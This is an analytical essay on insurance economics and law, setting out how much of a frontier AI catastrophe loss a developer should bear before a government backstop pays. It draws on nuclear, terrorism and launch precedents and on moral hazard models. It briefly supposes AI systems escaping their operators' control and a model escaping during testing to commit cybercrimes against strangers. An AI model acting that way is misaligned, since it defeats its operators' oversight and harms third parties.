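# How much loss a frontier AI developer should bear before a public catastrophe backstop pays

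## What a retention is and where the public money would begin

A public catastrophe backstop is a government promise to pay the part of a disaster's losses above a stated amount. The United States has backstops for nuclear accidents, terrorist attacks and commercial rocket launches. Several groups of researchers now propose one for frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models. No country appears to have enacted one. Such a law must set how much of each loss the developer pays before anyone else does. Insurers call that amount the retention.

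*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study led by a company that sells AI insurance, estimates that AI-assisted bioterrorism or AI systems escaping their operators' control could cause direct losses of hundreds of billions of dollars or more. For comparison, it puts the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States at over $10 trillion. Insurers, however, already call a loss of some hundreds of millions of dollars a catastrophe. A developer with a $300 million retention would bear all of a loss that size, but only 0.1% of a $300 billion loss.

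### One loss of $30 billion

Suppose that Congress has passed a backstop law, a developer's model helps a criminal group disable a regional power grid, and courts hold the developer liable for $30 billion of damage. Four payers then share the bill in a fixed order, each paying once the one before it reaches its limit. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Layer | Part of the loss | Who pays | Payment on a $30 billion loss |
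|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | First $1 billion | The developer | $1 billion |
| Private insurance | $1 billion to $2 billion | The developer's insurers | $1 billion |
| Industry layer | $2 billion to $12 billion | All frontier developers jointly | $10 billion |
| Backstop | Above $12 billion | The government | $18 billion |

A smaller loss of $600 million would fall on the developer alone. A loss of $5 billion would use up the retention and the insurance, take $3 billion from the industry layer, and cost the public nothing.

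A layer's attachment point is the size of loss at which that layer begins to pay. In the table, private insurance attaches at $1 billion, the industry layer at $2 billion and the government's backstop at $12 billion. The backstop's attachment point is twelve times the $1 billion retention, and a law can change either number without changing the other. If Congress removed the industry layer, the backstop would attach at $2 billion and taxpayers would pay $28 billion of the same loss, but the retention would stay the same.

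The developer's total cost can also exceed its retention, because the firm at fault usually contributes to the industry layer, which is money that all the firms in an industry pay jointly after one of them causes a loss. If five developers split the $10 billion equally, the one that caused the blackout owes $2 billion in addition to its first $1 billion. It pays $3 billion in total, a tenth of the damage, and four competitors that did nothing wrong pay $8 billion between them. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes pooling the industry's money instead through a mutual insurer that the frontier companies would own together. Dattani expects that the members would enforce standards and review one another's incidents because their own money would be at stake.

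A trigger is a condition that an event must meet before the backstop applies. It is often a minimum loss, which makes it easy to confuse with an attachment point. If the invented law has a trigger of $20 billion, a $15 billion loss exceeds the government's $12 billion attachment point but does not meet the trigger. The government pays nothing, and the developer bears the top $3 billion, or victims do if the developer cannot pay. The $30 billion loss meets the trigger, so the government pays everything above $12 billion, including the part between $12 billion and $20 billion. A trigger can also be a formal finding, such as an official's certification that the event was of the kind the law covers.

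All of this assumes agreement on what counts as one event, which is fairly clear with a power grid. Suppose instead that a fault in one widely used model costs 3,000 businesses $10 million each. The total is again $30 billion, but if the law treats each business's loss as a separate event, none comes near the $1 billion retention, and the developer owes the entire sum while the insurers, the other developers and the government owe nothing. If the law treats the fault as a single event, the table applies. Trout and colleagues count three providers supplying the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so such a fault is a real possibility. They advise insurers to specify in their contracts which common causes join separate losses into one. A backstop statute would need the same clause, which could shift more money between the parties than a change in the retention would.

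### Whose money fills the first layer

The primary layer is the first money that must be available for victims, whether it comes from the firm or its insurer. In the hypothetical tower, the developer pays for this layer from its own funds. None of the three American laws that AI proposals usually copy works that way.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs liability for nuclear power accidents. Trout and colleagues describe three tiers: traditional insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the reactor industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers losses beyond that. The statute is vaguer about the top tier. It caps the industry's liability at the sum of the two lower tiers and commits Congress to review any larger accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public. Operators buy insurance for the first tier, so an operator that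 has an accident is out the premiums it has paid, and probably pays higher ones later, but its insurers pay the first $500 million.

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers bear a large deductible. When an attack destroys an office building, the owner claims on a commercial policy and bears only that policy's small deductible. The insurer pays the claim, absorbs losses up to its own statutory deductible, and recovers from the Treasury most of what it pays beyond that. The owner is a victim of the attack, whereas an AI developer may have caused the harm. A backstop for AI that copied this deductible would therefore need to specify who bears it. It could fall on the developer's liability insurers or on the insurers of the businesses that the AI system damaged, but in neither case would the developer bear it.

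Commercial launch law comes closest to letting a company choose between paying for damage itself and insuring against it. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses launches, sets an amount of third-party damage that each launch company must be able to cover. The company may show that it has the money or buy insurance for the full amount.

A proposal that puts "the first $1 billion" on the developer can mean three different things, only the first of which is a retention in the strict sense. If the developer must bear the sum itself, a catastrophe costs it $1 billion. If it may insure the sum under a policy with a $50 million deductible, the same catastrophe costs it $50 million, plus the premiums it has paid every year. If the sum is an insurer's deductible, as in the terrorism insurance model, the developer may lose no more than it would under an ordinary policy.

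One clear advantage of required insurance over a true retention is that the money exists on the day of the accident. A developer required to pay the first $1 billion itself can pay only what it owns, and if it is judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it could owe), some of that first layer of losses goes unpaid. The drawback of insurance is that the developer's incentive to take care now depends on its insurer, which has to tell careful clients from careless ones and charge them differently. At present insurers mostly cannot do this for AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers cannot see which models their clients run, how the clients govern them, or whether the safety controls that clients claim to have exist.

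### Why the government would pay, and why it would not pay first

The most obvious reason for a backstop is to compensate victims. Private payers run out of money at some point, and after that the victims of a $30 billion accident would collect nothing more unless the state stepped in.

Governments also want to keep ordinary insurance on sale after a disaster. Hemenway (2026), in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*, notes that standard commercial policies covered terrorism until September 2001. Insurers then excluded it. Businesses could no longer meet the insurance conditions in their bank loans, and Trout and colleagues connect this with grounded airlines and halted construction projects. They put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $42 billion for destroyed property and $14 billion for lost lives.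 However, they attribute most of the total to consumers' fear and give no separate figure for the harm caused by the insurers' withdrawal. The episode therefore supports the claim that losing insurance cover makes a disaster worse, but doesn't show by how much.

Insurers have started to retreat from AI risk before any catastrophe has happened. CSIS reports that state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages from corporate policies, and that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. These filings mostly concern businesses that use AI, and many only give the insurer the option to exclude AI damages later. A backstop that starts paying at $12 billion in losses could help an insurer that fears thousands of simultaneous claims from one faulty model, but it would do little for a single retailer whose chatbot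 insults customers.

Trout and colleagues add a third argument, which may be the best. Governments rescue people and critical industries after disasters whatever they promised beforehand, so taxpayers already back losses from AI catastrophes without setting any conditions. If Congress formally committed to this support in advance, it could ask for security requirements, disclosure or a fee in exchange. They point out that Price-Anderson has earned the government modest net revenue.

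The usual reason for making the developer pay first is moral hazard, the fall in care that follows when someone else will bear the loss. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard, while crediting Price-Anderson with keeping nuclear companies accountable. Another reason is fairness to taxpayers. A developer's shareholders keep the profits from a risky model, and most people would think it odd for the public to bear the first losses. Finally, a federal office should not be processing claims for leaked customer data, deleted code and improper refunds, which Trout and colleagues call the "bread and butter" of AI insurance.

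These reasons support different amounts. A retention of a few tens of millions of dollars would keep small claims away from the Treasury. Fairness seems to require much more from a firm worth hundreds of billions. Giving the firm enough reason to take care might require still more, or less than one would think if the firm could never pay the sum anyway.

### American law in late 2026

Congress has enacted no backstop for AI. The CSIS paper proposes that it prepare one in stages, modelled on Price-Anderson, and Trout and colleagues sketch a similar layered scheme. The terms of the terrorism programme are also unsettled. Rosanes (2026), in *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, reported at the end of September that the two chambers had passed seven-year extensions with different thresholds.

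Without a backstop, the developer's retention is in a sense unlimited, because it owes whatever a court awards, less whatever its insurers pay, until its assets run out. But a court must first find it liable, and it is uncertain when one would. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays for damage done by a rogue AI agent, or on how careful a developer has to be. The business that deployed the agent may share the blame or carry all of it. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to software that acts on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and one of Trout's co-authors, that an agent might do something the law would punish if a person did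 it, and that the victims might still find nobody to hold liable.

A retention is a share of what the developer owes, so a developer that owes nothing, because it took reasonable care or because its customer was at fault, pays nothing however large the retention is. Proposals in Congress would partly settle when developers are liable. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would go further and hold developers liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. The retention would then apply to every covered loss, whereas under a negligence rule it would apply only when victims could prove a lapse.

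The White House has so far preferred lawsuits to new safety rules. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a federal "liability shield" for AI companies, calling it "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). A shield cancels the victim's claim, whereas a backstop pays it. But Bessent also refused to let the government take over the companies' responsibility, and that objection applies to a backstop with a small retention. It applies much less to one that pays only after the developer has paid heavily.

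On October 9 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences if they did not. By November 12 the approach had changed. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that officials at a White House meeting that day urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that companies would report critical incidents more readily. Regulatory liability is a company's exposure to action by those agencies, so the recommendation would not change a victim's right to sue the developer for damages.

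## How the size of the retention affects spending on safety

A developer that pays for only part of a catastrophe gets only part of the benefit of preventing it. Economists study this with a simple model of accidents. The developer spends x dollars a year on care (any precaution against a catastrophe). A catastrophe would do L dollars of damage and has probability p(x) in any year. This probability falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. R is the retention, and A is the developer's reachable assets, meaning what claimants could in practice collect from it.

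After a catastrophe the developer pays m, the smallest of L, R and A. Its expected cost per year is x + p(x) × m, whereas society's is x + p(x) × L. The developer increases its safety budget x until one more dollar lowers its own expected payment by only a dollar, which happens when −p′(x) × m = 1. Here −p′(x) is the reduction in probability from spending one more dollar. Society would be better off if the developer continued until −p′(x) × L = 1. If L is $100 billion and m is $1 billion, the developer stops when one more dollar spent on safety would still prevent $100 of expected damage.

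For now, assume that courts make the developer pay for every catastrophe it causes, that it does not insure its retention, and that the government charges the same for the backstop however careful the developer is. R should also include whatever the developer owes to an industry layer, but the examples below leave out that amount.

### A $300 million safety programme

Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, and $300 million a year of safety work would cut its annual probability from 1% to 0.5%. The work would save society an expected $500 million a year (0.5% of $100 billion), $200 million more than it costs. The developer itself would save an expected 0.5% a year of whatever it would have to pay after a catastrophe.

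| Retention | Developer's yearly saving if it could pay any sum | Developer's yearly saving with $30 billion of reachable assets |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $60 billion | $300 million | $150 million |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $150 million |

With a $500 million retention, the developer would spend $300 million a year to save $2.5 million. The spending breaks even only when the retention reaches $60 billion. If the developer's reachable assets are $30 billion, the spending never breaks even, and Congress could raise the retention from $30 billion to $60 billion or $100 billion without changing the developer's incentives.

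The break-even retention for any precaution is its yearly cost divided by the reduction in the yearly probability of a catastrophe. Cheap precautions therefore break even at much lower retentions. If a $2 million yearly test cut the probability from 1% to 0.9%, a developer would pay for it at any retention above $2 billion. At a retention of $500 million, the developer would not buy the test, although it would save society an expected $100 million a year.

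The $60 billion figure also assumes that the developer must buy the whole programme or none of it. Suppose instead that it can spend any amount, and that every $300 million halves the remaining probability of a catastrophe. A developer with a $60 billion retention would then minimise its costs by spending about $140 million a year, and one with a retention below about $43 billion would spend nothing. The best amount for society would be about $360 million a year. These figures depend on the shape of p(x), which nobody knows for frontier AI.

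### Developers that cannot pay, or do not have to

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how limited assets affect the care injurers take. In its example, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. If the law makes injurers pay for all the harm they cause, those with very low assets take no care, and the rest take more care the more they own.

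A retention affects a rich developer the way limited assets affect a poorer one. *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) analyses limited assets and legal caps on liability as one problem, because in both cases the injurer ignores any damage above the limit. So a developer with $30 billion of assets and a $500 million retention has the same incentive as a developer that owns only $500 million. With no backstop, the richer developer would save $150 million a year by adopting the safety programme. A backstop with a $500 million retention would guarantee payment to victims but cut that saving to $2.5 million, removing more than 98% of the developer's financial reason to protect them.

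The retention also affects whether a developer releases a risky model. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Suppose a model would earn its developer $400 million a year, with a 1% annual risk of $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so unless users benefit greatly from the model, society is better off without it. But the developer gains by releasing it if the retention is below $40 billion.

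These figures assume strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A negligence rule gives it a stronger reason to meet the legal standard of care, because it then owes nothing. If courts treated the $300 million programme as that standard, adopting it would remove the developer's entire 1% chance of paying, whereas under strict liability it only reduces that chance to 0.5%. The break-even retention would therefore fall from $60 billion to $30 billion. This advantage depends on courts knowing which precautions to require, and so far they have few precedents for AI. Shavell also points out that careful injurers under a negligence rule don't pay for the harm that remains, so they may still do too much of a risky activity.

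Developers may not make up the difference by buying insurance. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that it would never otherwise bear. A risk-neutral injurer, meaning one that cares only about its average costs, would therefore buy none. Congress could require full insurance. In Shavell's model, this produces the right amount of care if insurers can observe care and set premiums by it. If they cannot, the injurer takes no care, because its own assets are no longer at stake.

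Congress could also require developers to hold enough assets to pay. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules can undesirably keep some firms out of an activity. The 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but has an expected loss of only $100,000, because accidents are rare. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who have less but would willingly pay the $100,000.

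Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental damage that find limited assets strongly affect firms' behaviour, including one by Judson Boomhower on drilling companies. The paper also reports that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. In theory, though, care is cheaper for a firm that would lose everything in an accident, because the money it spends on care might otherwise have gone to its victims. This discount is only as large as the probability of the accident, or about one cent on the dollar at a 1% risk.

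Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, finds little sign that the major AI developers are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they could owe, and thinks other distortions matter more. However, Trout's article counts any loss above $100 million as catastrophic, and a firm that could pay $100 million many times over might still be unable to pay $100 billion. Even if a developer could pay for the whole loss, a low retention would weaken its incentive to spend on safety, because it would bear only a small part of that loss.

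### Preventing a catastrophe and limiting its damage

The $300 million programme makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't reduce the harm if one happens. Other precautions reduce only the harm. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest use the example of a ship, whose owner can buy better navigation equipment to avoid a wreck and lifeboats to save people if a wreck happens. For an AI developer, testing whether a model can help build weapons before releasing it is like the navigation equipment, while a system that can quickly shut down every running copy is more like the lifeboats.

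Suppose such a shutdown system costs $100 million a year and reduces the damage from a catastrophe from $100 billion to $40 billion, while the annual probability stays at 1%. Society's expected losses fall by $600 million a year. A developer with a $20 billion retention gains nothing, because it pays $20 billion either way. In general, once losses exceed the retention, the developer has no financial reason to stop them from growing.

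Dari Mattiacci and de Geest calculate that an injurer will adopt a precaution of this kind only if the limit is at least the damage that would remain, plus the yearly cost of the precaution divided by the probability of an accident. For the shutdown system, that is $40 billion plus $10 billion, or $50 billion. Below that figure, the developer buys nothing, not even a cheaper, weaker version. With $30 billion of reachable assets, it would not install the system at any retention.

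A limit just below the threshold can lead a company to spend too much on preventing accidents and nothing on reducing the harm they do. A shipowner who has skipped the lifeboats faces a larger bill after a wreck, and may therefore spend more on navigation than is best for society. Similarly, a developer with a retention of perhaps $45 billion might spend too much on testing and nothing on the ability to shut its models down.

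A developer that bears only a small part of the loss from a catastrophe may save money by risking one instead of paying to prevent it. *Insurance and Catastrophes* (Zeckhauser 1995) gives the example of a company that owns a contaminated site. It can clean up the site for 100, or do nothing and accept a 20% chance of a leak that costs 1,000. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 200, so the company should clean up. But suppose its insurance policy has a deductible of 200 and makes it pay 10% of any loss above that. A leak then costs the company only 280, and the expected cost of doing nothing falls to 56, so it does nothing. A developer with slight evidence of a dangerous flaw in a popular model faces much the same choice. It can withdraw the model and certainly lose revenue, or leave it on sale and accept a small chance of a catastrophe, with the government paying most of the cost.

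Congress could address this by making the developer pay a share of the losses above its retention. Suppose the retention is $1 billion and the developer also pays one-sixth of everything above it. The shutdown system would reduce the damage by $60 billion and the developer's payment by $10 billion. At a 1% annual probability of catastrophe, the developer would save an expected $100 million a year, which equals the cost of the system. It would pay $17.5 billion in total for a $100 billion catastrophe, which a developer with $30 billion could afford. A fixed retention with no sharing above it would have to be $50 billion to have the same effect. For precautions that limit damage, how the developer's payment rises with the loss can therefore matter more than the size of the retention.

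### What the theory of deductibles supports

A retention looks like a very large deductible, but the theory behind deductibles gives less support to a fixed retention than one might expect.

The economic study of moral hazard began with Arrow (1963), *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*. The usual remedy since then, according to the survey by Parra and Winter (2023), *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, has been to leave some of the risk with the insured person, who could pay either a deductible or a percentage of every loss. Arrow argued for deductibles in particular, but Zeckhauser traces that argument to insurers' overheads and profits. Customers have to cover these, and bearing small losses is the least harmful way for them to do so.

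Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) compared insurers that can observe care with insurers that cannot, assuming that a loss has only one possible size. Under that assumption, a deductible and a percentage share are equivalent. Bengt Holmström distinguished the two in the same year by letting the size vary. In Parra and Winter's account, Holmström showed that a pure deductible is best if care affects only the probability of an accident. In that case, once an accident has happened, its size is not evidence of how careful the person was, so charging more for a bigger loss would expose the person to more risk without giving them more reason to take care.

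If care affects only the size of the loss, the best policy covers small losses in full and leaves part of the large ones with the insured, because a large loss is then a sign of carelessness. Zeckhauser compared ordinary deductibles with policies that cap the insurer's payment, so that the insured bears the largest losses. The capped policy did better in both numerical examples, although other numbers could reverse the result. A public backstop does the reverse, leaving the largest losses with the government. Someone other than the developer has to bear them, because no developer could pay the top of a $100 billion loss, but that reason has little to do with incentives.

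The theory also assumes that the insured person dislikes risk and pays a fair premium. The best deductible balances the value of more care against the discomfort of bearing risk. Trout treats firms as typically risk-neutral, and a large company whose shareholders own many other stocks has little reason to dislike risk. If it paid a fair premium, this theory would give almost no reason to insure it. In these models, the insured person suffers the loss, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be party to the contract between the developer and the government. The deductible results therefore give some support to having the developer bear a first layer of loss, provided that prevention matters more than damage limitation, but they do not support keeping that layer small.

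### Why developers may be more careful than the model predicts

The model includes only the money a developer pays to claimants. A catastrophe could also drive away the developer's customers and staff, or lead a regulator to close it. If that destroyed $40 billion of future profits, a $20 billion retention would be enough to make the $300 million programme worthwhile. For a developer that investors value at $500 billion, losing 12% of that value would be enough to make the programme worthwhile even with no retention.

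I think this is the best argument that a modest retention would do little harm.

A developer's incentive to take care is weaker for some kinds of accident than for others. Trout distinguishes accidents that harm a firm's customers from those that harm outsiders. Customers can leave a firm whose product has hurt them, so the market already gives it a reason to take care. A developer would face less of this pressure if its model escaped during testing and committed cybercrimes against strangers. Trout also expects a serious accident to damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but the developer at fault would bear only its own share of that damage. A firm that would collapse after $20 billion of damage has no more to lose at $100 billion, so the fear of collapse gives it no reason to build the shutdown system.

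Owners who fear losing the business may even take too much care. Trout describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners lose their future profits as well as their current assets if the firm becomes insolvent. If an accident is the most likely cause of insolvency, the firm can spend more on care than is efficient. If weak profits are the more likely cause, it spends even less than the judgment-proof model predicts, because safety spending makes bankruptcy more likely. Studies fit this pattern, finding that firms with lower profit margins tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries, though tight budgets alone could explain that.

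### Why they may be less careful

Overconfident founders could make even a very high retention ineffective. If the true annual risk is 1%, but the founders believe it is 0.1% and that the safety programme would halve it, they will calculate a break-even retention of $600 billion, six times the damage. Trout expects overconfidence to be common among young companies backed by venture capital, and notes that people often round very small probabilities down to zero. Managers' short tenures add to the problem, because with a 1% annual risk, an executive who stays for three years has a 97% chance of leaving before a catastrophe happens. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government fee that rises with the assessed risk, which an overconfident company would have to pay every year, whatever its founders believed.

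Competition can have a similarly large effect. If the safety programme also delayed new models, and the developer lost $1 billion a year in sales to its rivals, its break-even retention would rise from $60 billion to $260 billion. Society would lose much less than $1 billion, since the rivals would make most of those sales. Raising every developer's retention would make accidents more expensive for all of them but would not change the reward for releasing a model first.

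Rivals can also copy safety research, so the developer that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. If one discovery halved the risk at five developers, each with a 1% annual chance of causing $100 billion of damage, expected damage would fall by $2.5 billion a year. The developer that paid for the research would save at most $500 million of that, even if it were liable for all the damage its own models caused, so no retention could close the gap. Trout suggests that insurers could help by funding shared research, as American car insurers do through a joint institute that rates vehicles for crash safety.

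Developers may also expect the government to rescue them. Trout calls the resulting loss of care "charity hazard". A developer that saw a 50% chance of the government paying its $20 billion retention would treat it as a $10 billion retention. A high retention therefore has its full effect only if developers believe the government would enforce it against a company that much of the economy might depend on.

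Firms close to insolvency are the hardest to influence, because they have little left to lose. Zeckhauser gives the example of Nick Leeson, whose trading losses brought down Barings Bank. After losing a great deal, Leeson gambled more. A developer that is running out of money might likewise release a model of doubtful safety, since a success could save the company and a catastrophe would only bankrupt it sooner. Evans and Gilpatric favour minimum asset requirements for firms in this position. Trout objects that such a requirement brings a firm closer to closure, because the firm must stop operating if its assets fall below the minimum.

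A high retention can itself put a developer in this position. If a company with $30 billion of reachable assets pays a $20 billion retention after one accident, it has $10 billion left. Its yearly saving from the $300 million safety programme then falls from $100 million to $50 million, even though the accident has just given everyone reason to want the company to be more careful.

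## Attaching the backstop where private insurance runs out

Some proposals would have insurers pay first, so that an accident doesn't drain the developer's assets. Each developer would have to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms, and the rest of the industry or the government would pay for losses above that coverage. Congress adopted this rule for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act, and both CSIS and Trout and colleagues favour a similar rule for AI.

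Supporters of a backstop think the government should insure only what nobody else will. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide the first layer of cover and help with pricing and claims, while governments supply most of the money for the largest disasters. CSIS wants federal money to supplement the industry's money by covering losses above it, so that insurers and developers still bear some of the loss when a disaster happens.

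Insurers also have staff who can pay victims quickly. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. In total they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half the available cover.

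### How nuclear law sets the primary layer

The Price-Anderson Act requires every large power reactor to be insured for "the maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms from private sources". In practice, American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that sells all of this cover, sets the amount. On July 14, 2023, the pool wrote to the NRC that it would raise its maximum from $450 million to $500 million on January 1, 2024. The NRC published a matching requirement in October, which took effect the same day as the increase.

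The NRC did not ask for public comments before raising the required primary insurance to $500 million. According to the Federal Register's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023), the Act left the agency no discretion, so comments could not have changed the amount. The insurance pool had last raised its limit in 2017 and follows no fixed schedule. Operators buy $500 million of coverage per site, regardless of how many reactors it has.

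When Congress passed the Act in 1957, insurers offered $60 million in coverage, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft NRC report to Congress. The table gives that sum and some later ones in 2024 dollars, converted using annual averages of the US consumer price index.

| Year | Primary layer | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | About $670 million |
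| 1979, at Three Mile Island | $140 million | About $605 million |
| 1989 | $200 million | About $505 million |
| 2017 | $450 million | About $575 million |
| 2024 | $500 million | $500 million |

The limit on private insurance for reactors is more than eight times what it was in 1957, but about a quarter smaller after inflation. It shrank in real terms even though insuring reactors has been profitable, according to Trout's 2025 article on regulation by insurance. The article also reports that the pool's members have kept more of the risk over time and passed less of it to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), which suggests that their confidence grew even as real cover fell.

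### What pays after the insurance

In 1957 public money started where private insurance ended. The government promised $500 million on top of the insurers' $60 million, and the Act capped total liability at $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to phase out the federal share as the industry's own money grew. Reactor owners would instead contribute to an industry layer after an accident at any of their plants. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, which raised the combined total of insurance and the industry layer above $560 million. As Arceneaux and colleagues explain, this effectively ended the federal promise for large operating reactors. The promise still covers smaller ones, whose required insurance depends partly on their power.

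If an accident exhausted the $500 million of insurance today, each owner would owe up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the scheme. The NRC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) limits the charge to about $24.7 million per reactor per year, so a full payment would take seven annual instalments. Congress requires the NRC to raise both amounts with consumer prices at least every five years, but it set no such requirement for the insurers' layer.

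If a court finds that damages may exceed both layers, each owner can owe another 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor. This adds about $750 million and brings the total to just over $16 billion. Once payouts pass 15% of the funds, a federal district court must approve a plan that sets which claims to pay first.

After that, no further money is guaranteed. In 1988 Congress made "full and prompt compensation" the goal but has not promised a sum. So for large reactors, Price-Anderson no longer has a backstop with a definite attachment point. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damages from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at more than $200 billion. After an American accident of that size, more than $180 billion of compensation would depend on a new vote in Congress.

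Two features of this scheme would be hard to reproduce for AI. First, the industry layer is large because 95 reactors contribute to it. If five frontier developers each owed $158 million, they would raise only $790 million. Second, a nuclear accident ruins the operator's own plant, which gives the operator a strong reason to prevent accidents even though it would pay only about $166 million per reactor towards a national disaster. The Three Mile Island cleanup cost about $973 million, far more than the insurers paid to the public, and the NRC now requires $1.06 billion of insurance for such on-site costs. An AI developer would not have this reason if its model helped criminals disable a power grid, because the model would still work afterwards.

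The history also shows that insurers' limits are a poor measure of what an industry can pay. Since 1957, the private money available to compensate nuclear victims has grown, in 2024 dollars, from about $670 million to more than $16 billion, and all of that growth came from reactor owners.

### The versions proposed for AI

In its September 2026 paper, CSIS argues that the backstop should be introduced in stages because nobody yet has the loss data to decide its size. Under its plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would first build a database of AI incidents. State and federal officials would also map which AI losses American businesses can insure, which CSIS says no institution has done. A law that sets the primary layer at whatever insurers will sell would need that map.

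CSIS also doubts that Congress could copy the nuclear scheme closely. Reactors are at known sites under one regulator, and an accident happens at one of them, whereas a fault in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. CSIS therefore wants a new way to divide the retention among model developers and the companies that use their models. It would also have Congress define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies the event. As a warning, it cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over some $1.4 billion after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied, and the two sides did not settle until January 2024.

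The paper's only two figures for an AI scheme are roughly $500 million of "private retention" and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. It credits both to the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, but that report does not propose them. In the report, the $500 million layer and the $13 billion layer above it are both for nuclear power. The report also includes a diagram of a possible AI scheme, with a note that the proportions are illustrative. It uses the phrase "low tens of billions" to describe catastrophes that would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity.

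CSIS adds that the order in which the layers pay matters more than the exact figures. But a statute also has to state an amount, and neither document derives one.

A public backstop could make developers less careful long before it paid anything. CSIS leaves this moral hazard out of its response to Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance scholars who expect a private AI insurance market to develop without help. CSIS argues that if they are right, the backstop would never pay and would cost nothing.

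Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes copying more of the nuclear regime. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, and would have to insure this liability. Victims could sue only the developer. Insurers could then commit more to each developer, since they would not have to hold money back for claims against its suppliers and customers over the same event.

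Trout's 2025 article suggests setting the minimum cover at $2 billion or more for the few developers at the frontier. Their policies could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, and a developer could not meet the requirement through a captive (an insurance company it owns). Trout does not expect insurers to offer this much voluntarily. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer and, if they failed to, would make insurance companies sell the cover through a joint pool. This rule sets the amount first and then uses the law to create the supply, whereas the nuclear rule bases the amount on the insurance already available.

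### How much cover AI developers could buy

The amount available depends heavily on which insurance one counts.

| Type of cover | Most that one company can buy | Share of a $30 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI policies, reported by CSIS | $25 million to $50 million | Less than 0.2% |
| OpenAI's reported cover for new AI risks, also from CSIS | About $300 million | 1% |
| Catastrophe cover insurers might offer under a mandate, from Trout | About $500 million | 1.7% |
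| The most that any large company buys across all its policies, estimated by Trout | At most $20 billion | 67% |

The $300 million figure comes from people who described OpenAI's policy to the Financial Times in October 2025. Anthropic agreed to pay five times as much, $1.5 billion, to settle one copyright case. An executive at Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that build frontier models.

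Even these sums may overstate the coverage available for a catastrophe. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer with $300 million of insurance might therefore collect nothing after the power grid disaster in the earlier example.

Trout asked insurers what would happen if the law required catastrophe cover. A few large insurers might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the policy limit per year. Trout expects the supply to fail much beyond $500 million. At those prices, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. The owner of a single-reactor nuclear site pays about $1.1 million for the same limit.

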